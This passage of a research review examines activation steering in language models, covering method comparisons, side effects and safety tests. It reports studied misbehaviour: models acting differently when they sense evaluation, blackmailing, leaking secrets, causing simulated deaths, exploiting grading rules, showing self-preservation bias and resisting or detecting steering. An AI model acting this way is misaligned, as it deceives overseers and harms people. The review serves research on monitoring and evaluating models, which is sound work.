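Their experiments covered seven behaviours, including refusal, corrigibility (accepting correction) and wealth seeking, in a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters. The table averages their results over the behaviours. The first two columns give the probability of the answer letter that shows the behaviour. The last column gives the difference in GPT-4's ratings of free text, on a scale from 1 to 10, between steering towards the behaviour and steering away from it.

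| Vector | Letters, steered towards | Letters, steered away | Difference in free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 71% | 23% | 1.09 |
| Classifier weights | 56% | 33% | 1.65 |
| Principal component of the differences | 53% | 42% | −0.05 |
| Principal component of the activations | 53% | 45% | 0.24 |

The mean difference performed best for all seven behaviours on the letters. In free text, it performed best for four and the classifier for three, but the classifier had a higher average because of its very large effect on corrigibility (7.58 points). The evidence that the mean difference is generally best is therefore good for letters but mixed for free text.

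The comparison on letters also tested the methods over different ranges of offset size, because Im and Li chose a multiplier between 0.5 and 3 for every vector even though the vectors differed in length. They scaled the principal components to a length of 1 and left the mean difference at its natural length. For corrigibility, the principal component of the activations gave 63.9% when steering towards the behaviour and 63.1% when steering away, about as expected if the vector was too short to have any effect. Im and Li also found that the classifier's vector pointed in a similar direction to the mean difference but was much shorter. Searching a wider range of multipliers might have narrowed the gaps between the mean difference and the other two methods.

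They also looked separately at questions where the unsteered model already preferred the desired answer. On these, the mean difference lowered that answer's probability for every behaviour, by 7 to 53 percentage points, while the classifier raised it slightly. This seems to contradict Hundia and colleagues, whose vector left such answers almost unchanged. But the figures probably come from different settings than the main results. For corrigibility, the drop was 44 points, so the probability of these answers ended at 56% at most. An overall average of 86% would then be possible only if the unsteered model was right on less than a third of the questions. The principal components, which had almost no effect, suggest that it was right on about 60%. The result shows that a mean-difference vector can spoil good answers, but it probably doesn't show how often this happens at a well-chosen strength.

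### Direction and length

Adding a vector to an activation turns the activation towards that vector and changes its length, so a single strength setting controls both effects. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separates these effects by comparing six ways of applying the same mean-difference vector.

| Method | Keeps the length | Gives every token the same cosine |
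|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition (CAA) | No | No |
| Fixed addition, then restoring the length | Yes | No |
| Addition matched to each token | No | Yes |
| Rotation to a set cosine | Yes | Yes |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | Yes | No |
| Rotation to a set cosine, then scaling | No | Yes |

Aparin and Gaintseva searched for the strength at which the fixed methods gave the same average cosine similarity between the steered activation and the vector as the other methods, so that all the methods turned the activations equally far on average. They used seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets, one on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment.

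Almost all the information about concepts was in the direction of the activations. Linear classifiers did about as well on activations rescaled to equal length as on the originals, and classifiers given only the length did little better than chance.

Even when matched addition and rotation turned an activation to the same direction, its length affected how well the model worked. If an activation starts at right angles to the vector and the target cosine is 0.7, matched addition leaves the perpendicular part unchanged and makes the whole activation 40% longer. Rotation keeps the total length the same, so it shrinks the perpendicular part to 71% of its size. At high cosines, rotation raised perplexity on Wikipedia text far more than matched addition did, and it lowered MMLU accuracy more. Making the rotated activation 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the task scores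 by at most about 2.5 points. This was the largest increase tested, so a larger one might work better.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation with a larger norm has room for more information about the context. This is doubtful, at least in models like Llama, because the next layer normalises its input and so receives the same vector whatever the original norm. A larger norm does reduce the influence of later layers, because what they add is smaller relative to the residual stream. If steering disturbs what those layers compute, a larger norm would limit the damage.

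Length does not fully explain the results either. Fixed addition behaved much the same whether or not the length was restored afterwards, and the two versions differ in nothing else. Rotation by a fixed angle raised perplexity much more than length-preserving addition did, so how the push is spread over the tokens also matters.

These results all come from one layer, three quarters of the way through each model, which is later than the best layer for CAA in most of Raj's tests. Perplexity on existing Wikipedia text also doesn't measure repetition in the steered model's own output.

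### What else changes

Ostermann and colleagues rate adaptation methods on eight criteria. They count specificity as a strength of steering, meaning that it changes little besides its target. Two studies that measured behaviours other than the target give reason to doubt this.

In *SteeringControl*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less bias. They then tested the models on all the behaviours they had not steered, including ten further ones such as sycophancy, moral judgement and scientific reasoning. They scored each method by the share of the possible improvement it achieved, so a rise from 60% to 80% counts as one half.

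No method was best at everything. Removing the mean-difference direction from the activations worked best on average but had the largest side effects. The affine version by Marshall and colleagues, which measures from the average activation when the property is absent, was somewhat less effective but had notably fewer side effects. Truthfulness and reasoning, which researchers usually check, changed fairly little. Social behaviours such as sycophancy and claiming human traits changed more, so the usual checks miss much of the damage. Conditional steering, which acts only when the activations resemble those of the intended kind of prompt, gave most of the best compromises between effectiveness and side effects.

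The ranking of the five methods is less reliable than these patterns. The methods differ in their prompts, operations, layers and tokens, so it is unclear which difference mattered. The range of strengths also seems to have limited the methods that add a vector. Siu and colleagues scaled every direction, apparently to a length of 1, and tried whole-number strengths from −3 to 3. Klerings and colleagues needed much longer vectors in the same two models. The range does not limit methods that remove a direction, and only those methods made refusal easy to steer.

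Side effects can be larger than the intended effect. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, steered three models towards corrigibility and measured how often they went along with 1,073 harmful requests. Their remedy, Supervised Transcoder Replacement, changes the part of the network that receives the vector. They replace one feed-forward part with a transcoder, a wider network in which few units are active at a time, and train it together with a temporary steering vector. The training has three aims:

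1. Steering should increase the target behaviour.
2. Under the same steering, the model should respond to harmful requests as the original model does.
3. Without steering, the model should behave as before.

They then discard the temporary vector, freeze the transcoder and compute an ordinary steering vector inside it. In the table, the first number in each cell is the preference for accepting correction and the second is the success rate of harmful requests, both in per cent. OPIUM is an existing method that trains the vector itself to leave safety behaviour unchanged.

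| Model | Unsteered | CAA | CAA with transcoder | OPIUM | OPIUM with transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 77.1 / 11.4 | 80.3 / 45.9 | 79.5 / 14.5 | 80.7 / 38.9 | 79.4 / 13.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.7 / 17.2 | 83.2 / 25.8 | 82.2 / 14.4 | 80.8 / 17.4 | 80.2 / 16.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2 / 10.9 | 81.5 / 32.8 | 84.1 / 12.3 | 81.4 / 26.3 | 84.1 / 12.4 |

In Gemma 3 4B, CAA raised the target score by 3 points and quadrupled the success rate of harmful requests. Adding the transcoder preserved most of the gain and nearly all of the model's safety. Because the effect on the target is almost equal with and without the transcoder, the side effects can be compared fairly. The comparison is less fair in its use of data, since the transcoder learned from harmful requests that were not in CAA's data. OPIUM also learned from such requests, so it is the better baseline. Adding the transcoder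 to OPIUM still helped greatly in both Gemma models but made no clear difference in Llama.

Part of the larger gains on the target in Gemma 3 12B came from installing the transcoder, which raised the preference for accepting correction from 73.2% to 78.2% before any steering. The protection also covers only what the training included. The three test sets were new, but they all consisted of harmful requests, so they would have missed a vector that made the model more sycophantic.

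### Output scores or activations?

None of these comparisons includes a method that adds offsets to the output scores, and neither do the ratings by Ostermann and colleagues. The tests of SWAI likewise left out activation steering.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, did test both kinds, though on different tasks. On the output side they chose DoLa, which aims to make answers more factual. It reads an early layer with the logit lens and scores each plausible token x by

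log q_final(x) − log q_early(x),

where q_final and q_early are the probabilities from the last layer and the early one. This is contrastive decoding with an early layer in place of a small model. On the activation side they tested function vectors and the similar task vectors, which replace an activation with one recorded after worked examples. They used 11 tasks, such as antonyms, capitals and translation.

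| Method | Models | Test | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoLa | 10 | Any gain in accuracy on TruthfulQA | 8 of 10 models |
| Function vectors, original settings | Up to 36 | 90% of the accuracy with five examples in the prompt | 80% of model–task pairs |
| Function vectors, full search | Up to 36 | Same | 48% |
| Task vectors | Up to 36 | Same | 65% |

These rates don't rank the methods, because matching a prompt with five examples is much harder than improving at all. They do show that results from one or two models generalise badly. DoLa's original tests used only the first Llama models, and the 7-billion-parameter version was one of the two models that improved here. Part of the published gain for that model came from a scoring error. Correcting it reduced the result on one measure from 0.64 to 0.52, compared with 0.41 without DoLa. Accuracy fell in three models, including the two largest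 from the Llama 2 and Qwen 2 families. All these figures are optimistic, because Da Silva and colleagues report results from the best settings they found.

The assumptions behind the methods failed in different ways. DoLa relies on the right answer becoming more probable relative to the wrong ones between early and late layers. In the models that Da Silva and colleagues examined, the probabilities of right and wrong answers rose sharply at the same layer, so subtracting an early layer's predictions could do little to separate them. Function vectors rely on a few attention heads carrying the task. For capitals in one Mistral model, the vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, about half of the model's heads.

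Without a shared test, the two places for an offset can still be compared on practical grounds.

| | Offset to the output scores | Offset to the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Next-token scores; DoLa also needs an inner layer | Activations inside the model |
| Preparation | A table of word counts, or two trained helper models | Contrasting examples and a search for layer and strength |
| Cost per token | Almost none for a table; two extra model runs for a pair of helpers | Almost none for a fixed vector |
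| Predictability | Exact for the next token | Has to be measured |
| Typical failures | Repeated words, or the right words with the wrong meaning | Inputs that move the wrong way, weakened refusals, incoherent text |

The methods differ most in how much they can change beyond word choice. A fixed table of offsets works better for reading level than for toxicity. A pair of helper models can do more, as proxy-tuning did on arithmetic problems, but the helpers must already have the relevant ability. A vector added to an early or middle layer, like the one for "name the capital", can use information already stored in the steered model's later layers.

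The same later layers cause the side effects. When a bonus is added to plain words, the table shows which tokens it favours, but nothing about a corrigibility vector shows in advance that it will make a model four times as likely to comply with a harmful request. This favours trying a score offset first for a change of style, if a prompt isn't enough. A table of word offsets can't change what the model does with a question, so that kind of change requires either training helpers or testing a vector for side effects.

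TruthfulQA would be an obvious benchmark for comparing the two directly, since DoLa and all six of Aparin and Gaintseva's methods already have results on it. Those results come from different prompts and settings, so someone would have to run both kinds of offset on the same models, choosing each strength so that accuracy on unrelated questions falls by the same amount. They could then compare the gain in truthful answers, in both free text and multiple choice.

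## Evidence from the largest models

Most experiments so far used models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion. Only the companies that own the strongest closed models can add vectors to them. For models with more than 10 billion parameters, the evidence consists of a few studies of open models, mostly with 70 billion parameters or fewer, and short passages in developers' safety reports.

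### Open models with 30 to 70 billion parameters

*From Behavior to Mechanism* gives the clearest record of how the effect of steering changes with its strength in a 70-billion-parameter model. It uses mildly inappropriate requests, such as one for a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. Llama 3.3 70B answered some of these and asked a clarifying question in response to others. The steering vector is the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last token of the prompt, computed from 50 requests and scaled to a length of 1. The test used 50 other requests and greedy decoding, with the vector added at layer 40 of 80 at every token position.

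| Strength | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of clarifying questions | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The share rises at every step, and the text stayed fluent at a strength of 12, where the added vector is about as long as the stream (median length 12.1). But the rise isn't proportional to the strength. Moving from 0 to −3 lowers the log-odds of the share by 1.25, while moving from 0 to 3 raises them by 0.41. Greedy decoding gives one answer per request at each strength, so the table counts how many requests have crossed their thresholds and can't show whether the model's response to any one request is linear.

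Removing the direction at all 80 layers cut the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 in one half of the requests and from 23 to 5 in the other. Only two of the 34 answers that changed category moved the wrong way, a far smaller share than the third of inputs that Braun and colleagues found moving the wrong way in Llama 2 7B. Removing a random direction changed almost nothing, but this control is weaker than it looks. An activation with 8,192 entries typically extends along a random direction by only about 1% of its length, so there is little to remove. The study did not compare the added vector with a random one.

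In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) report that steering steadily shifted the outputs of five Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Their software steers models spread over several graphics cards, and they tested it on two-option questions about corrigibility, self-awareness and power-seeking. At layer 35 of Llama 3.1 70B, a straight line explained 85% of the variance in the answers for steering strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. They left out higher strengths because the effect levels off there, so the chosen range favours a straight line.

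Their comparison between model sizes isn't reliable. They report slopes of 0.72 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.68 for the 8-billion one, but they attribute the smaller model's results to "layers 35 and 62", and it has only 32 layers. The caption of a table on processing speed also still contains an instruction to replace dummy values with measured results. The law that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to Llama 3.1 70B is better evidence that average log-odds respond almost linearly at this size.

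Steering can also work in a mixture-of-experts model, where a vector might change which experts run. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) took the weights of linear probes for five traits, projected them through a sparse autoencoder's decoder and steered with the results. The largest effect, on autonomy, was about one standard deviation. But all five vectors changed the model's general readiness to act independently, so adding two of them to combine two traits would mostly increase that readiness further.

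### Vectors in developers' safety tests

In 2024 Anthropic steered a version of its Claude model with a sparse-autoencoder feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. According to the blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, "Golden Gate Claude" mentioned the bridge all the time, whether or not it was relevant, rather than cleverly guiding conversations towards it. A reader of the post remembers that the model often tried to talk about something else and sometimes briefly succeeded.

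Anthropic has since used vectors to test whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a safety test. According to notes on *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no misaligned answers in such tests before its release in 2025, but it mentioned being evaluated over 80% of the time in its written reasoning. The notes also report that suppressing this awareness with one vector left the rate of misaligned answers unchanged, while another vector raised it to 8%. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) reported modest effects from inhibiting the same kind of representation, as quoted in *avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering*.

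It is hard to know which vector gives the right result, because nobody knows how Claude would have behaved if it had believed the test was real use. Hua and colleagues (2026) therefore built a case with a known answer. They trained a model to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code more often during evaluations than in deployment. A steering vector then made the model write code during evaluations as it did in deployment. They had computed the vector from the model before this training, so the method didn't depend on examples of the behaviour they wanted to uncover.

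Outsiders can't repeat the tests on Claude, but they can try the method on an open model. A team at the UK AI Security Institute did this with GLM-5, in a scenario where the model can blackmail someone. According to Smith's AI-generated news summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, the team steered all layers at once, as Anthropic had. They tried the vectors for evaluation and deployment as well as unrelated ones, such as the difference between placing a book on the bottom shelf and on the top shelf.

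The bookshelf vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector for evaluation awareness did. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf made the model say it was in an evaluation, and it didn't blackmail anyone. Effects could also reverse as the steering strength increased. The team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real differences between behaviour in tests and in use, but it wants more evidence.

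When steering is weak, any vector has an effect roughly proportional to its strength, so reversing the vector reverses the effect, whatever it represents. Opposite effects from opposite directions are therefore not evidence that the vector's meaning matters. A better check would test whether the evaluation vector's effect is unusual compared with those of many unrelated vectors of equal length, as Raj did with sets of 20 controls.

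Qwen3.6 27B, slightly smaller than the other models here, shows the same problem with a random vector. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* uses 270 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt says that a script will check the answer and the other says that a person will. The researchers added the mean difference at layer 36, at every token position. A reader repeated some of the tests with a vector made in the same way and with a random vector of equal length. The first number in each cell is for a strength of −0.3 (towards the human grader) and the second is for 0.3 (towards the script). The sign is arbitrary for the random vector.

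| Test | Grader vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Causes a death in a simulated scenario | 14% / 84% | 54% / 36% |
| Leaks company secrets in a simulated scenario | 34% / 92% | 94% / 48% |
| Exploits the stated grading rule (gap in score) | 5 / 32 | 17 / 14 |
| Correct answers on TruthfulQA | 88.1% / 79.6% | 85.3% / 85.7% |

Reversing the random vector changed the leaking rate by 46 percentage points, not much less than the 58 points for the grader vector. All these rates are multiples of 2%, so each cell probably had 50 runs, and a 46-point change is too large to be sampling noise. On the other three tests, the grader vector had a much larger effect than the random one. When a scenario involves one drastic decision, the model's choice may be easy to change in either direction. One random vector is too few to show how unusual a 46-point change is.

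The grader vector's effect on the simulated death also flattened quickly, at 88% for a strength of 0.1 and 84% for 0.3. Strong steering towards the human grader made the model more often write friendly prose about competition mathematics problems instead of committing to an answer.

Steering in opposite directions doesn't always have opposite effects. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B both ways along a direction for evaluation awareness. Increasing awareness lowered the measured rate of self-preservation bias from 56.7% to 39.9%. Suppressing awareness left the rate almost unchanged, probably because there was little to suppress. Words that indicate awareness appeared in only 0.8% of the unsteered model's reasoning.

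According to *Split Personality* (bigsnarfdude, 2026), Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview describes internal features that represent an action as a breach of the rules, and whose effect depends on how strongly they are activated. At low activation, they make the breach more likely, apparently by bringing the idea to mind, but at high activation their effect is different. If that is right, a test at a single strength could give the wrong sign for the effect.

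### Models that notice or counteract a vector

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that a model can sometimes recover while the steering continues. They asked five models to explain things, such as how to organise a closet, and steered every generated token with an unrelated sparse-autoencoder feature. For each feature, they set the strength so that first attempts at an answer averaged 30 out of 100.

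In one case, Llama 3.3 70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while a feature for body positions was active. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation. The judge scored the first attempt 0 and the second 75. (The second still included an irrelevant law of optics.)

The model restarted in this way in 7.4% of 4,877 answers and improved in about half of those, or 3.8% of the total. The rate was below 1% in Llama 3.1 8B and in three Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers. Recovery was most common slightly below the calibrated strength, because weaker steering seldom took the answer off topic and stronger steering made the text too repetitive for the model to recover.

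McKenzie and colleagues say they can't tell whether size, design or training explains the difference between models. They also steered the 70-billion-parameter model 41% of the way through and Llama 3.1 8B 59% of the way through, so the larger model had more of its network left in which to recover. The count includes only explicit restarts, so it would miss a smaller model that drifted back to the subject without one.

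A steered model might restart its answer because it detects the added vector or because the text it has already written is off topic. To test this, the researchers gave off-topic openings from steered answers to the unsteered model. The unsteered model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded. The steered model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases in the matching comparison. The off-topic text is therefore enough to explain the restarts, and steering makes recovery harder.

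It is less clear why the answer stays on topic after a correction. In 447 cases, the text after a correction scored 54.5 for relevance. When the researchers started a steered answer with an on-topic passage of the same length, the continuation scored 30.4, and without the passage it scored 8.7. They conclude that recent on-topic text accounts for only about half of the recovery. Selection may explain some of the rest, because they counted a case as a recovery only if the later attempt scored higher, but did not filter the comparison texts this way.

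Other results suggest that experimenters can partly control resistance. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while switching off similarly active random features had no such effect. Instructing the model to stop and get back on track after going off topic raised restarts to 31.7% and successful recoveries to 14.8%.

A model can also learn to report an added vector directly. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to detect added vectors and name the concepts they stood for. They added each vector at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the network. Before training, the models detected at most 8.1% of vectors. Afterwards, Qwen2.5 32B detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts it hadn't trained on and named 71.2% of the concepts. Llama 3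 70B detected 86.9%. None of the models reported a vector when there was none.

The models learned to detect only a fairly narrow range of steering vectors. They were trained on mean-difference vectors, and Gemma 2 9B detected other kinds only if they pointed in a similar direction. It detected 91% of vectors from logistic regression but 1% of first principal components, even when the vectors had equal length. An evaluator could therefore probably avoid detection by computing the vector differently.

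Detection didn't help the models resist. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards wrong answers on 150 factual questions, and every model gave the wrong answer more often after the training than before, by 4 to 25 percentage points. One reason is that strong steering made the original models incoherent, and incoherent output doesn't count as the chosen wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent. The training also made Qwen2.5 32B comply with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1%, even without steering. These results show that a model can detect a vector and still follow it, but they don't show whether detection would help a model that the training hadn't weakened.

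### Does steering get harder as models grow?

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that steering is useful only within a range of strengths. A weaker vector has little effect because the model recovers from it, and a stronger one makes the text incoherent. The post predicts that this range will disappear as models get better at recovering. It warns that this could happen quickly, since models' awareness of being evaluated went from a curiosity in early 2024 to a serious obstacle for testers by late 2025.

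The post tests the idea by trying to make Gemma 3 models say that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The added vector is the difference between "owl" and "hawk" in a single sentence. Smaller models said "owl" while still able to solve most of five simple programming problems. The largest ones became incoherent before they said "owl". Two more questions, tried only on the three smaller models, showed the same trend.

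Readers replied that this was the simplest form of steering and that better vectors might work at any size. One had steered Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters by a different method, using directions taken from the weights, and saw no clear limit. The post's author agreed that a specific false fact is probably an unusually hard target, because larger models may store facts more redundantly, but objected that a safety measure is fragile if it depends on people continually inventing better vectors.

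In Fonseca Rivera and Africa's experiment with false facts, steering was only slightly less effective on a model more than four times the size. Averaged over six steering strengths, it made the original Qwen2.5 7B give the chosen wrong answer 24.2% of the time and the original Qwen2.5 32B 21.2% of the time.

Evidence on other properties is mixed. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compared OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 16 method-dataset combinations, using a score that combines success, coherence and variety. The smaller model did significantly better on eight and the larger on two. McKenzie and colleagues also cite *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) as finding that CAA becomes less effective as models grow. Billa found the opposite among much smaller Pythia models. Steering worked for 5 of 23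 question families at 160 million parameters and 9 at 6.9 billion, with little change above 2.8 billion.

These studies measure different things, and a larger model may need a different layer or a longer vector. A fair test would compare models of different sizes from one family, with examples, tuning and coherence matched, and set steering strength relative to the norm of the residual stream. If the range of usable strengths still narrowed with size, better tuning would be unlikely to fix it.
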